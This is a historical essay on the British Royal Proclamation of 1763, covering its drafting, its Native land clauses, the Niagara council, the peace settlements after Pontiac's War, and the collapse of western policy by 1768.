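On 7 October 1763, while Pontiac was still besieging Detroit, George III issued a proclamation that closed the country west of the Appalachians to colonial settlement. Most of it dealt with other matters, including governments for four new colonies (Quebec, East Florida, West Florida and Grenada) and land for soldiers who had served in America. The clauses on Native land come near the end. Ministers had decided to ban western settlement before they knew there was a war, so the ban was not a concession that the warriors had won, although its timing makes it look like one.

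### The clauses on Native land

In the *Royal Proclamation of 1763*, the king called it "just and reasonable, and essential to Our Interest" that nobody should disturb the nations under his protection on land they had not ceded or sold to him. He reserved this land for their use as "Hunting Grounds." The reserve stretched from the Appalachians to the Mississippi and included the Great Lakes, but excluded Quebec, the Floridas and the territory of the Hudson's Bay Company. The term "Hunting Grounds" described the region poorly, because it was full of villages and cornfields, which the reservation also covered.

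The next clauses barred governors of the older colonies from ordering surveys or issuing titles beyond the sources of the rivers that flow into the Atlantic, a watershed that became known as the Proclamation Line. Governors also could not grant unceded Native land anywhere else, so the rule protected some land east of the line as well. Colonists could not buy, settle or occupy the reserved country without a royal licence. Those who had already settled there, "wilfully or inadvertently", had to leave at once.

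The king said buyers of Native land had committed "great Frauds and Abuses", so the proclamation barred private persons from buying it in the parts of the colonies open to settlement. If the owners wanted to sell, the governor or commander-in-chief had to buy the land in the king's name, at a public assembly of the nation called for that purpose. In proprietary colonies such as Pennsylvania, he had to buy it for the proprietors.

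This rule made some old frauds much harder, since a speculator could no longer buy land privately from a few people who had no right to sell it. But it also left a nation that wanted to sell with only one lawful buyer. In terms of the bargaining model, the nation lost the outside option of selling to someone else, although it could still refuse to sell. Private buyers had cheated so often that most nations probably gained more from the protection than they lost in price. A harder problem was who should attend the assembly when several nations used the same land. The Six Nations and the Ohio nations both claimed the upper Ohio, and the king did not explain whose consent would count.

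The last of these clauses opened trade with the nations to every British subject who took out a free licence and gave security for good behaviour. A trader who broke the regulations, which nobody had yet written, would lose both the licence and the security.

### What the king kept back

The king reserved the land under his "Sovereignty, Protection, and Dominion", although the nations of the interior considered themselves allies of the Crown at most. In effect, he was allowing them to use land they already held. The wording had become milder during drafting. In August the Board of Trade called the nations his "Subjects", while the final text describes them as people "with whom We are connected".

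He also made the main protections temporary. The ban on grants by the older colonies applied "for the present, and until Our further Pleasure be known", and the reservation of the western country was also "for the present". The ban on private purchases had no time limit.

No Native nation agreed to any of this or had a chance to object. The Board wrote to Johnson on 5 August. GRASAC's *Lords of Trade to Sir William Johnston, August 5, 1763*, a catalogue entry by a Great Lakes research group, summarises the letter as a proposal that depended on his advice because he knew the nations. But he could hardly have answered in time, because the king signed nine weeks later and a letter from America could take more than five weeks to reach the Board.

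Many of the nations' other complaints went unanswered. The king offered no presents or gunpowder, and he kept his forts. In May his secretary of state, Lord Egremont, had written that Britain might need forts in Native country "with their Consent". When the Board replied in June, it planned for garrisons there without mentioning consent.

### Before and after the news of war

*Documents Relating to the Constitutional History of Canada 1759-1791, Part I* (Shortt and Doughty, 1918) prints the letters in which ministers worked out the plan. Egremont opened the discussion on 5 May 1763, two days before Pontiac's first attempt on Detroit, by asking the Board of Trade how to govern and defend the new territories. He told the Board that the Crown would acquire Native hunting lands "by fair Purchase only". He had already sent the king's orders on this to the governors of Virginia, the Carolinas and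 Georgia, in a circular that the Board's *Journal, May 1763* (1935) dates to 16 March. The governors had also been under orders since December 1761 not to grant land that Native people claimed.

On 8 June the Board of Trade proposed to leave a large territory around the Great Lakes as Native country, "open to Trade, but not to Grants and Settlements". The siege of Detroit had begun a month earlier, but news of it could not have crossed the Atlantic yet. According to the Board's *Journal, August 1763* (1935), a letter that the governor of New Jersey wrote on 27 June came before the Board on 4 August, and Detroit was much farther away than New Jersey.

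The king approved the ban on 14 July. Egremont's letter conveying the king's approval does not mention a war, and already describes the ban as holding "for the present". As early as June, the Board had written that no settlement was intended there "immediately at least". The temporary wording was therefore probably not a trick to calm the warriors.

War first appears in the drafting papers on 5 August, when the Board asked the king to issue a proclamation at once. It cited Native complaints, with "the actual Disturbances in Consequence", and the fact that the king had already decided to permit no grants or settlements beyond fixed bounds. Egremont died later that month. His successor, Lord Halifax, agreed on 19 September and added several subjects for the Board to include, partly to win back Native friendship more quickly.

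| Measure | First appearance in these letters | Did the writer know of the war? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying hunting lands only by fair purchase | Egremont, 5 May | No |
| No grants or settlement beyond fixed bounds | Board, 8 June | No |
| Regulated trade open to all the colonies | Board, 8 June | No |
| A public proclamation | Board, 5 August | Yes |
| Ban on private land purchases | Halifax, 19 September | Yes |
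| Licences and security for traders | Halifax, 19 September | Yes |

The war affected both when and how the government announced the ban. In June the Board had planned to set the limits in its instructions to each governor. The proclamation turned these instructions into a public promise that Native leaders could quote to British officials. The war may also have produced the ban on private purchases, although complaints about land fraud were decades old and Halifax did not connect this measure to the fighting in particular.

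The Board of Trade drafted the proclamation quickly. Its *Journal, September 1763* (1935) shows that the Board ordered a draft on 28 September, the day it read a letter from Johnson about the hostilities. It discussed the draft over the next two days and sent it to Halifax on 4 October, and the king signed it on 7 October. Haste probably contributed to the faults in the line. In its *Report of the Lords Commissioners for Trade and Plantations* (1772), the Board conceded that the line had lacked precision and that some settlers beyond it had legal titles.

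The ban on western settlement was therefore a policy that ministers had already chosen. Without Pontiac's War, they would probably have sent it to the governors as an instruction. But the nations' capacity to do harm had helped bring about the ban even before the fighting at Detroit began. Egremont had told the Board to guard against both a European attack and "Indian Disturbances", and he considered the second more urgent. He wanted to prevent another frontier war, and the raids of the 1750s had shown how destructive one could be. He was not competing with France for Native support, because France had given up its claims three months earlier.

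European rivalry still mattered in a smaller way. Egremont wanted to attach the reserved country to Canada because he feared that another power might occupy it if no British governor had authority there. The Board objected that this would make Britain's title seem to rest on the French cession alone. It claimed an older and fairer title through British sovereignty over the Native nations, especially the Six Nations, and wanted Native people to have the right "Impressions" of this. Fear of a foreign claim gave ministers a reason to assert sovereignty over the land, but it did not lead them to offer its inhabitants better terms.

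### Trade, authority and cost

Ministers also had commercial reasons for the line. In its June report, the Board complained that governors in the old colonies had granted so much land to speculators that other colonists had to take up manufacturing or move over the mountains. It wanted these colonists to go to Nova Scotia, Georgia and the Floridas instead, where they could ship raw materials to Britain and buy British goods. It drew narrow boundaries for Canada to keep the French inhabitants near the St Lawrence and within reach of British trade and courts. It expected the fur trade, which France had dominated, to pass entirely to British subjects.

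Nine years later, the Board said that the Proclamation's "two capital objects" had been to keep settlers within reach of British trade and to keep them under British authority. The Board was then arguing against a plan by Thomas Walpole, Benjamin Franklin and their partners for a new colony on the Ohio, so it had reason to stress these objects. It quoted its own report of 1768, in which it had argued that inland settlers could not afford to ship their produce to Britain and would end up making their own goods, and that the fur trade depended on leaving Native hunters undisturbed.

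In December 1767, however, when the Board was arguing for a new boundary, it gave a different explanation. It wrote in a letter, printed by Encyclopedia Virginia, that Native complaints about encroachment had "occasioned the provisional management in the proclamation". The Board seems to have stressed whichever motive suited its argument at the time, but the papers of 1763 contain evidence for both. Some of the people it consulted that year warned that inland colonies would turn to manufacturing and then seek independence, although others thought that spreading settlers over more land would prevent manufacturing.

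Saving money was another reason for the line. Virginia Places' *The Proclamation Line of 1763* explains the line partly as a way to reduce the need for forts and troops. This fits Egremont's May letter, in which he preferred "conciliating the Minds of the Indians" to building forts. The June report fits less well, since the Board wanted a large force in each new colony and garrisons in Native country. Ministers hoped to avoid the cost of another war, but they did not plan to bring the army home. Egremont had also asked how the colonies could help pay for the troops in the way "least Burthensome and most palatable" to them. The Board replied that it lacked the information to advise him.

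Virginia Places presents the Proclamation as a royal version of the line in the earlier Treaty of Easton. The two are similar, but at Easton the Penns had given back only land that their agents had bought in Pennsylvania, whereas the king now restrained every colony. Egremont and the Board did not mention the treaty in their main letters. Egremont did write of securing to the nations the possessions and rights that they had enjoyed and "are entitled to", so he evidently thought the policy was obligatory as well as prudent.

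### Who would enforce it

The king forbade settlement "on Pain of Our Displeasure" but set no fine or other punishment and assigned no one to remove the squatters. Army and Indian Department officers could arrest people who had fled into the reserved country to escape criminal charges, and send them back for trial to the colony where the crime took place. The clause did not cover a farmer who had crossed the mountains without committing a crime, or a colonist who killed a Native person in the reserved country, where there was no colony to hold the trial.

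Ministers had foreseen part of the problem. Egremont had warned in July that the interior would attract criminals if it had no civil government, which was one reason he wanted to attach it to Canada. The Board replied that only the garrisons could exercise authority there, so the governor of Canada would either become commander-in-chief in practice or quarrel endlessly with the army. It suggested giving the commander-in-chief a commission to govern the interior, but first wanted more information from him and the Indian Department. The king signed the Proclamation before this question was settled. Watson finds that the powers it gave the army were too weak to keep peace on the frontier.

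The army also had a conflict of interest, because many of the men who would have to keep settlers out of the west were looking for land themselves. The king had promised 5,000 acres to each field officer, 3,000 to each captain and 50 to each private who qualified. They could take this land in any of the mainland colonies, but not beyond the line.

### First reactions

Nova Scotia Archives' *By the King, A Proclamation* reproduces a copy that reached Halifax and was in print there by January 1764. Johnson issued *A Proclamation* from his house in New York on 24 December 1763, ordering everyone in his jurisdiction to obey the king's text and promising to enforce it as far as he could. He described that jurisdiction as the country "justly" claimed by the Six Nations and their allies and dependants, although the king had not endorsed any nation's claim over another's.

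Little evidence survives of what Native leaders thought of the Proclamation in its first months, when many of them were still at war with Britain. Johnson took it to a great council at Niagara in the summer of 1764. On one copy of Johnson's notice, his son John wrote that he had signed it "at the earnest Request" of the Nipissings, former allies of France. The note is undated and may be later, but the Nipissings clearly valued a signed copy. This counts against the anthropologist Charles Hudson's remark, quoted in Daily Kos' *Indians 201 The Royal Proclamation of 1763*, that neither colonists nor Native people took the boundary seriously. Hudson was writing about the south-east, however, where the reaction may have been different. His claim that Britain lacked the means to enforce the boundary is better supported.

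Virginia's speculators had the most to lose. The Ohio Company's grant lay beyond the line, and so did land Virginia had promised its soldiers in 1754. George Washington, who had a claim to some of that land, saw the Proclamation as a temporary measure to calm Native people. He read the text correctly, since the king had written "for the present". Mount Vernon's *Proclamation Line of 1763* describes a lasting resentment among the colony's wealthy families that helped push them towards rebellion in the next decade. However, most historians do not think the boundary dispute directly caused the American Revolution.

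Others tried to have the boundary moved or to keep land they had already acquired. Thomas Penn, one of Pennsylvania's proprietors, wrote to the president of the Board in May 1764 about a new boundary. The next month, according to its journal on British History Online, the Board received a memorial from George Croghan, Johnson's deputy, about lands Native people had granted him. Croghan had warned the army that the Ohio nations were alarmed about their country, but he was also a private buyer of Native land, a business the king had just banned.

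### In Canadian law

The Proclamation still has legal force in Canada. Section 25 of the Constitution Act, 1982 prevents the Charter of Rights and Freedoms from reducing the rights that the Proclamation recognised. Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *250th Anniversary of the Royal Proclamation of 1763* (2012) traces Canada's process for making treaties with First Nations to the Proclamation.

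## Peace councils and the return of gifts, 1764–1768

In January 1764 Lord Halifax, the secretary of state, wrote to General Gage that the nations had met with neglect and an "apparent Contempt of Their Consequence, either as Friend or Foe" (quoted in Watson). Many people in London and America blamed this treatment for Pontiac's War. Over the next three years British officers restored several concessions that Amherst had withdrawn. They gave presents again, reopened trade and paid compensation for the dead, although they no longer had to compete with a French army for allies. They also kept most of the western forts and demanded captives, hostages and land.

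### The council at Niagara

Johnson spent the winter of 1763–64 calling the western nations to a council. Algonquin and Nipissing messengers carried strings of wampum and a printed copy of the Proclamation around the lakes for him, according to *Wampum at Niagara* (1997), by the legal scholar John Borrows. Johnson wanted a "Treaty of Offensive and Defensive Alliance" in which Britain would promise open trade at the main posts, no settlement without the nations' permission, and punishment for anyone who robbed or murdered their people. He wanted to record the terms on a large belt with pictures, because the nations paid most attention to their own forms of treaty-making.

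More than 2,000 people came to Fort Niagara in July 1764. In his *Letter to Cadwallader Colden* of 23 August, Johnson thought it might be the largest Native gathering ever held. He listed Wyandots, Odawas, Ojibwes, Sauks, Foxes, Ho-Chunks and Menominees, along with the Six Nations warriors who had travelled with him. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Niagara, 1764* counts about 24 nations. Anishinabek News' *The Treaty of Niagara and the Belt of the Covenant Chain* (2021) adds delegates from Nova Scotia and possibly some Lakota and Cree. Borrows's figure of about 2,000 chiefs must be too high, since Johnson's figure covered everyone who came.

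Many of Britain's enemies stayed away from Niagara. Pontiac remained on the Maumee with about 300 followers, the Potawatomis did not trust the British enough to come, and the Shawnees and Delawares watched events from the Scioto River. Most of the western nations that did come brought good references from Major Gladwin and other officers, and reminded Johnson how well they had treated the soldiers from Green Bay and Michilimackinac. Johnson therefore mainly strengthened ties with people who had fought little or not at all. He made peace with only two groups of former enemies, the Senecas of the Genesee valley and some of the Wyandots.

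Johnson hoped to deal with each nation separately, but the chiefs kept conferring among themselves and held together. He offered them trade if they agreed and threatened them with the army and the Six Nations if they did not. On 28 July, according to the summary in GRASAC's *Niagara Congress Minutes, July 28, 1764*, he stressed that the English were now the only people left to trade with. This was probably his strongest argument, because the war had stopped their trade and Johnson found them "verry Solicitous" to have it back. He let them buy what they could with the few furs they had brought, but he still would not sell them ammunition, nearly four years after Amherst had begun his cuts with gunpowder in 1760.

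The two sides exchanged about 84 belts. On 31 July Johnson gave the western nations a large Covenant Chain belt showing two figures holding hands. He asked them to show it to every nation and then keep one end with the Ojibwes of the upper lakes. The other end would figuratively stay at his house. He also handed out presents and 24 medals showing a Native man and a colonist smoking together under a tree. These medals marked an alliance between peoples, unlike Amherst's, which had rewarded individual men for one campaign.

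Johnson promised that regular presents would resume. In return, the western nations agreed to recover prisoners from Britain's enemies and to let a garrison return to Michilimackinac. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, Johnson promised that Britain would compensate the traders for their losses, but he told Colden that the nations had promised to obtain that compensation.

### Whether Niagara made the Proclamation a treaty

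Borrows argues that the Proclamation became half of a treaty at Niagara and that nobody can interpret it without the other half, though Canadian lawyers have often read it as the king's decision alone. The king's text contradicted itself by protecting Native land while claiming sovereignty over it. Johnson then presented the Proclamation to the assembled nations, who accepted it through speeches, presents and wampum. Borrows therefore gives their understanding of the terms as much weight as the king's wording.

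To recover that understanding, Borrows relies on the two-row belt, which he says the nations used at Niagara to record the agreement. Its two purple rows stand for a canoe and a ship travelling down the same river, with neither crew steering the other's vessel. If that was the agreement, the Crown had promised not to interfere in Native government or land use. Borrows also cites later evidence. In 1818 an Anishinaabe speaker named Orcarta laid a belt of 1764 before British officers on Lake Huron and repeated the promises Johnson had made with it. In 1847 government commissioners in Canada reported that Native people regarded the Proclamation as "their charter" and had kept a copy.

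Johnson's plans support much of this argument. Before the council he wrote that Britain would promise to make no settlements without permission, the Proclamation's central promise, and he called the result a treaty. Borrows writes that Johnson read out the Proclamation's terms, but GRASAC's *Niagara Congress Minutes, July 17, 1764* notes that he explained its contents that day without naming it. Johnson's report to Colden mentions the Proclamation only in connection with traders' passes and squatters. The nations that stayed away accepted nothing at Niagara, and those that came had heard Johnson threaten to destroy them.

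Borrows's evidence for non-interference is weaker than his evidence for an alliance. He takes his account of the two-row belt's meaning from Robert Williams, a modern legal scholar, and not from anyone at the council. Orcarta remembered peace, friendship, presents, a promise of help and Johnson calling the nations his children, but he did not mention two vessels. The Canadian government does not recognise Niagara as a treaty. Still, the council very probably produced an alliance that included the Proclamation's main promise about land, at least for the nations that took part. It is much less certain that the Crown also gave up its claim to sovereignty, although Johnson himself did not believe that the nations had ever accepted that claim.

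### The terms of peace

The Senecas of the Genesee had attacked the Niagara portage in 1763, and they made large concessions for peace. They arrived late because of rumours that Johnson planned treachery. They brought 14 prisoners, left two hostages, and gave the king a strip of land four miles deep on each side of the Niagara River, from Lake Ontario to Lake Erie. This was more than twice what their deputies had offered in the spring. Gage had also demanded that British subjects be allowed to use the portage without paying anyone. The Canadian Encyclopedia calls the transfer one of the first land cessions under the Proclamation's rules. The Senecas did cede the land at a public council, but they did so as a condition of peace after a war, and Johnson mentions no payment in his letter.

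Colonel Bradstreet, who took an army west from Niagara that August, asked for terms the nations found harder to accept. At Presque Isle he made an unauthorised peace that required the Shawnees and Delawares to return their prisoners and drop all claims to the posts. It also required that any Native person accused of a crime against colonists be tried by a jury of half Native people and half colonists. In September he made a treaty at Detroit in which the signers acknowledged that they were the king's subjects.

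Johnson warned Gage that the people at Detroit had not agreed to become subjects. None of the nations had a word for subjection, he wrote, and "the very Idea of Subjection would fill them with horror". Their speakers often called the king their father and offered to do as he wished, and British clerks then wrote down "subjects". The minutes of a 1751 conference recorded nine nations as acknowledging that they were subjects, but Johnson had been present and had heard no such acknowledgment. He added that tired and outnumbered people might agree to anything because they knew the British could not enforce it, and that trying to enforce it would bring on a worse war than the last.

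Johnson had his own reasons to discredit the treaty, since Bradstreet had been doing Johnson's job. But his explanation fits what "father" had long meant around the lakes. He also said much the same to his superiors, telling the Board of Trade in October 1764 that the western nations considered themselves "a free people". Richard White (2012) opens his chapter on the war, *Pontiac and the restoration of the middle ground*, with this remark.

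Colonel Bouquet, camped on the Muskingum that autumn, wanted the return of captives rather than declarations. He made the Ohio nations give up everyone they had taken and, Gage reported, "their Own Children born of white woman". Many of the captives had Native families by then. Bouquet also took six Delaware and six Shawnee hostages, though three of the Shawnees soon ran away. He barred the French from visiting the villages and left the final peace to Johnson.

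| Agreement | Main demands on the nations | Main British promises |
|---|---|---|
| Niagara, July 1764, western nations | Recover prisoners, compensate traders, readmit a garrison at Michilimackinac | Trade, presents and protection of their land |
| Niagara, August 1764, Senecas | Prisoners, hostages and land along the river | Peace |
| Detroit, September 1764, nations near the fort | Subjection to the king | Peace |
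| Muskingum, autumn 1764, Ohio nations | All captives, hostages, no dealings with the French | An end to the invasion |
| Johnson Hall, July 1765, Ohio nations | Remaining prisoners, free passage, a leading role for the Six Nations | Access to trade |
| Lake Ontario, July 1766, Pontiac and the lakes nations | Peace and entry into the Covenant Chain | Recognition and presents |

Johnson dropped the demand for sovereignty when he met the Ohio nations at his house in July 1765. Mullin (1993), in *Sir William Johnson's Reliance on the Six Nations*, argues that this let both the older civil chiefs and the younger warriors accept the peace. Bradstreet's terms had divided them badly. At one council George Croghan attended, two leading Delaware warriors who disagreed about accepting those terms stabbed each other.

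Watson points out that the British gave up almost nothing in the written treaties. They demanded prisoners, land and free navigation, and even the removal of French and black people from Native villages. He is right about the texts, but most of what the nations regained came from how officers behaved afterwards. Gage preferred this because he did not want anyone to think the war had won concessions. He first insisted on harsh terms and then told his officers to be generous.

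### Croghan in the Illinois country and Pontiac's peace

French officers still held the posts near the Mississippi in 1764, and Gage badly wanted them out. He wrote that once British troops surrounded the nations there, "they Must depend upon the English alone, for all their Supplys". He was about to restore some concessions that France had given, but he also meant to remove the last French alternative to British supplies.

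The British could not take the Illinois posts by force. Major Robert Farmar, who was to come up the Mississippi from the south, had orders to win the nations' consent with flattering speeches and presents. If those failed, he could threaten the nations, as long as he did not start a general war. Farmar had still not reached the posts when Croghan set out down the Ohio from Fort Pitt in 1765 to try diplomacy. Croghan's journey began badly when Pennsylvania frontiersmen destroyed goods meant for Fort Pitt, including some of his own. In *Letters of Gen. Thomas Gage*, Gage blamed Croghan for mixing private trade with the king's presents.

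Croghan took several Shawnee leaders with him. Warriors from the Illinois side attacked the party, killed three of the Shawnees and captured everyone else. When they realised that they had given the Shawnees cause for war, they freed Croghan and asked the British to make peace for them. Croghan used this request to get their permission for British troops to occupy the posts, and Captain Thomas Stirling and 100 soldiers took over that autumn. The British thus gained the Illinois country by mediating between two nations that did not want to fight each other, as a French governor would have done.

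Pontiac agreed to a preliminary peace in 1765 and met Johnson on Lake Ontario in July 1766. American Heritage's *Pontiac's War* (2026) quotes him telling Johnson that his people would expect "proper returns" if the British expected to keep the posts. This was the old claim that presents were a kind of rent. Gage did not accept it everywhere. A few months earlier, he had told Croghan that the Illinois nations had no right to charge for land where the French had settled, because those nations had followed the French there and had never asked them for payment.

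Johnson treated Pontiac as a chief of the alliance and gave him goods to distribute, much as Onontio would have done. Mullin thinks Pontiac accepted this role because he was losing ground at home to Charlot Kaské, the Shawnee leader who had gone to New Orleans for help, and needed Johnson's support. Johnson, who also needed support, brought Mohawks, Oneidas, Onondagas and Cayugas to the meeting but left them off the list of participants he sent to London. An Onondaga named Deiaquande gave Pontiac a belt and told him that the Six Nations' warriors expected the western nations to keep their agreements.

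Historians disagree about the Six Nations' role at the peace councils. Francis Jennings thought they wanted their old dominance back, and Michael McConnell saw their presence as a sign that Johnson refused to face how little authority they had in the west. Mullin argues that Johnson could not have managed without them. All three readings leave the western nations below the Six Nations, and Johnson had told the Board of Trade that he wanted the eastern and western nations to be jealous of each other. Britain and France had competed for the nations' friendship until 1760, but now the nations had to compete for Britain's favour.

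### Presents and consent under Gage

Gage shared Amherst's aim of getting the nations to accept British rule in the west, but disagreed with him about how to achieve it. Amherst had expected them to be industrious and afraid. Gage thought the nations had gone to war for sound political reasons and would keep the peace if it served them better. He told his officers to listen to complaints, prevent insults and take the advice of the Indian Department.

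Gage restored presents within limits. Officers could give small ones on suitable occasions, but he did not want Britain to become a tributary that paid whenever the nations chose to be angry. In January 1765 he wrote that presents "are not to be given profusely, but with a sparing hand", but the textbook *The American Promise* describes him as distributing gifts "profusely". His practice was probably between the two. When Captain William Murray spent more than usual on presents for the Shawnees at Fort Pitt in 1765, Gage approved and wrote that the government must either pay such bills or "have war again".

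The reasoning was partly financial. "If we had more troops we should make fewer presents," Gage told the governor of East Florida in 1764, adding that the cost of one regiment would bribe a great many Native people. Watson puts the army in America at 10,000 men in 1765, at a cost of £360,000 a year, or £36 a man. At that rate, a regiment of 500 would have cost about £18,000 a year. Watson also cites the historian Walter Dunn, who found that the army bought large quantities of goods for presents after the war, and that its total spending did much to balance the colonies' trade with Britain.

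Gage also asked for consent to new posts, which Amherst had not done at Sandusky. He told the engineer in charge of a new post at Iberville, near the Mississippi, to get permission from anyone with a claim to the land before starting work. When an officer wanted to farm Hog Island, near Detroit, to feed the garrison, Gage had him collect the marks of the nations concerned. He was less respectful of their claims where he thought they had no ancient right to the land. But asking for consent was a real change, and Gage made it because his army was too weak to act without consent.

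Despite his talk of Native people as subjects, Bradstreet had reached the same view by the time he left Niagara. According to Johnson, Bradstreet said he might set up a post, but it would be "entirely at the Indians discretion whether we shall keep it or not". Johnson wished that people had learned this sooner. The fighting had corrected the army's estimate of what a war would cost, and the British restored some concessions for that reason. French traders from New Orleans and across the Mississippi still had some influence, and Gage was complaining about them as late as 1769, but they could supply goods and could not provide an army.

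### The settlement of killings

Amherst had wanted Native people to answer to British law. In 1762 an enslaved Native man and woman killed the British trader who held them near Detroit, and Amherst ordered a public execution. The man escaped, and the army hanged the woman in April 1763. American Heritage presents the hanging as the event that set off Pontiac's War, because the Odawas took it as a claim that they too were now British subjects. War belts had been circulating for two years by then, so the hanging can only have sped up a move toward war that had already begun.

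After the war Gage and Johnson quietly stopped trying to apply British law to the nations of the Great Lakes. A Native person who killed a colonist could settle the matter by giving presents to the victim's family, and the Crown gave comparable goods to the relatives when a settler killed a Native person. The French governor, whom the nations called Onontio, had also compensated the families of the dead with gifts.

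Presents could console a victim's family but did not deter further killings, and colonists killed many Native people after 1764. In 1765 Parliament gave the army power to arrest suspects beyond the colonies' borders but required it to hand them to a magistrate in the nearest colony. Colonial courts did not allow Native people to testify, frontier juries would not convict, and suspects' friends broke them out of jail. In January 1768 a Pennsylvania settler named Frederick Stump and his servant killed about ten Native people. The authorities caught Stump, but he escaped.

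Gage claimed in October 1767 that only one such case had ended in satisfaction for the nations. He exaggerated slightly, since Watson finds that New Jersey had executed two men in 1766 for murdering a Native woman and that a soldier had been executed for a killing in Florida. But Gage had largely given up on the courts. In July 1766 he told Captain Murray that he wished the victims' people would catch the murderers and kill them "without further ceremony", and he forbade Murray to retaliate if they did. Few officers seem to have passed this on.

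Gage applied the same rule to whole colonies. When Cherokees killed 18 Virginians to avenge Cherokees whom colonists had murdered two years earlier, he thought they were entitled to some revenge because Virginia had given them neither presents nor justice. He objected only that they had gone too far, a marked change from Amherst's threats.

Native leaders often showed more patience than Gage expected. In 1765 the Seneca chief Ogista complained that white men had killed three of his people, but asked Johnson only to advise the killers to "do better in future". Two years later Croghan told some Delawares that the British were doing everything they could to bring murderers to trial. One of their headmen answered, "We thought you had Laws for that purpose."

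### The Plan of 1764

The Board of Trade's plan of 10 July 1764 would have dealt with some of these problems. It put trade and diplomacy under two superintendents, Johnson in the north and John Stuart in the south, and cancelled the colonies' own laws on these matters. In the north, traders could do business only at fixed posts and at set prices. Each post would have a commissary to supervise trade, an interpreter and a smith. The plan banned the sale of rum and would have let Native people give evidence in court. Johnson objected to the provision on evidence because he thought most Native people would not understand an oath, and he wanted to allow only practising Christians to testify.

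The Board estimated the cost at about £20,000 a year, a little more than the cost of one regiment, and expected a tax on the fur trade to pay for it. Parliament never passed the necessary laws or voted the money. The national debt had risen from £74.6 million to £132.6 million during the Seven Years' War. By the end of 1765, American protests against the Stamp Act, which taxed paper and documents, had also made any new colonial tax dangerous.

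Watson blames the repeal of the Stamp Act for the loss of a later western plan, which Lord Barrington, the secretary at war, drew up in May 1766. This is doubtful, because Parliament had repealed the tax two months earlier, so Barrington can hardly have been counting on the money. Watson's broader point is sound, since the government would not pay for the frontier itself and could not get the colonists to do so.

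Johnson and Gage put parts of the Plan into practice anyway. They confined traders to the posts and installed commissaries there, but without an act of Parliament they could not make anyone obey. Traders at Detroit argued that they had to follow only acts of Parliament, and just two of them had a licence. When the commander, Captain George Turnbull, asked the rest for a bond of £500 in New York money, they all refused, and he locked up two of them. Gage worried that traders would sue his officers, so he told them to let the commissaries take the lead and bear the risk.

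Some officers acted first. In Florida, one ordered a trader to replace a faulty kettle he had sold to a Choctaw customer, and put him in a dungeon for nine hours after he refused three times. The trader gave up the kettle and left the colony.

Many Native people disliked the new system too, since the French had let traders come to their villages. In 1766 an officer in Canada allowed a few traders to go out because he thought the hunters were desperate for goods and might turn violent. Other traders complained, and Gage made him stop. The nations had asked for honest trade, but the British offered to supervise it in a few distant places where they could not control the traders.

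### A restored middle ground or a cheaper copy

Richard White describes Pontiac's war in his chapter title as restoring the middle ground, and he has a good case. The British had failed to compel the nations and had gone back to persuading them with medals, presents, mediation and compensation for the dead. They did this without competition from another empire, which fits White's four conditions for a middle ground.

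But in his next chapter, *The British alliance*, White describes only a partial revival of the French alliance. Johnson copied its use of gifts, medals and chiefs and replaced French fathers with British ones, but he could not persuade the government to pay for it. Nor could he quickly create, through a few agents and commissaries, the ties that the French had built over generations of marriage and trade. Meanwhile, other British subjects were settling on Native land and killing its owners.

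The peace terms also suggest that the old alliance was not fully restored. Onontio had not taken hostages from his children or made them give up adopted relatives, and he had given presents in return for his posts, which grew decade after decade. Johnson's new alliance gave the nations more than Amherst had and less than France had, roughly as the bargaining model would predict for people who could still fight but had no one else to turn to. It was also less secure than the French alliance because it depended on ministers, who were short of money, still believing that another war would cost more than the presents.

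## How the boundary and the budget gave way, 1768–1774

In April 1768 ministers in London gave up trying to run the western fur trade. Lord Hillsborough, the secretary of state for the colonies, explained the decision in a circular letter to the governors (*Circular To the Governor of North Carolina*, Documenting the American South). The system of posts and commissaries cost more than it was worth, he wrote, and the officials who ran it lacked the authority to enforce it. He handed the regulation of trade back to the colonies, and the king ordered General Gage to close every interior post that public safety did not require. Niagara, Detroit and Michilimackinac would stay open.

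Ministers still wanted peace with the nations, but within six years the Ohio nations had lost the supervised trade, the commissaries' presents and their hunting grounds south of the Ohio River, and the Shawnees had fought a war with Virginia.

### The retrenchment of 1768

In 1767 Charles Townshend, the chancellor of the exchequer, put duties on tea and other colonial imports to help pay for the army in America. Colonists organised against these duties as they had against the Stamp Act, and ministers looked for savings instead. According to Watson, ministers expected to save on hauling food to remote forts, commissaries' wages and the presents commissaries bought. Gage could also move soldiers to the coast, where officials feared riots. The savings came slowly. The cost of the army in America peaked at £424,609 in 1771 and fell to £340,457 in 1773, after Gage had closed two large western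 forts.

Hillsborough also expected the withdrawal to change how colonists behaved. Garrisons in Native country had drawn the Crown into wars that colonists provoked. If the colonies had to fight such wars alone, he reasoned, they would control their own traders and settlers. He was prepared to accept "the temporary Abandonment of a few straggling Settlements" as a result. In terms of the bargaining model, he was moving the cost of war from Britain to the colonies to give them a reason to keep the peace.

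The colonies did almost nothing to regulate the trade, and by 1770 only West Florida had made rules for it. James Stevenson, the commander at Detroit, thought the colonies' interests were too divided for them ever to form a plan. Hillsborough made agreement harder. When he learned that commissioners from several colonies meant to discuss the trade together, he called such meetings dangerous because he feared any step towards colonial unity. A later official letter, also in Documenting the American South, described similar laws in each colony as the only remedy, but still suggested sending the draft to each governor separately.

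Without supervision, traders followed hunters into the woods, disturbed the game and sold rum. Some hunters traded all their skins for drink and came home to their families with nothing. Colonial boycotts of British imports also reduced the supply of goods the hunters wanted. In the spring of 1769 Gage asked the governors to provide commissaries, interpreters and smiths. When they did not, he had his officers pay for smiths and interpreters in a way that kept the wages out of the Indian Department's accounts. Like the post commanders who had bought presents without Amherst's knowledge, he thought that keeping the peace required spending that his superiors had forbidden.

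### Settlers the army could not remove

Hillsborough also told the colonies to pass laws against settlement beyond a new boundary that Johnson was about to negotiate. The army's experience suggested that keeping settlers out would be difficult. By 1766 about 500 families were living without legal title around Redstone Creek and the Cheat River, south of Fort Pitt, on the route that northern warriors took to fight the Cherokees. Most squatters could not afford to buy land, partly because speculators had driven up the price. In Northumberland County, on Pennsylvania's north-eastern frontier, a 1772 survey found that only two-fifths of households owned the land they lived on.

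Soldiers could not lawfully use force against civilians unless a governor or magistrate asked them to. Virginia and Pennsylvania both claimed Redstone, so Gage offered troops to both. Governor John Penn of Pennsylvania declined. Francis Fauquier, who governed Virginia, issued three proclamations warning the settlers that nobody would protect them, but he ignored the offer of troops. In September 1767 he admitted that only a military force could remove the settlers and said his own militia "would stand by these unlawful settlers". Watson thinks Fauquier feared his assembly. Virginians may also have worried that letting the army clear the land would weaken their claim to it. Gage would not act alone because his soldiers might have ended up in court.

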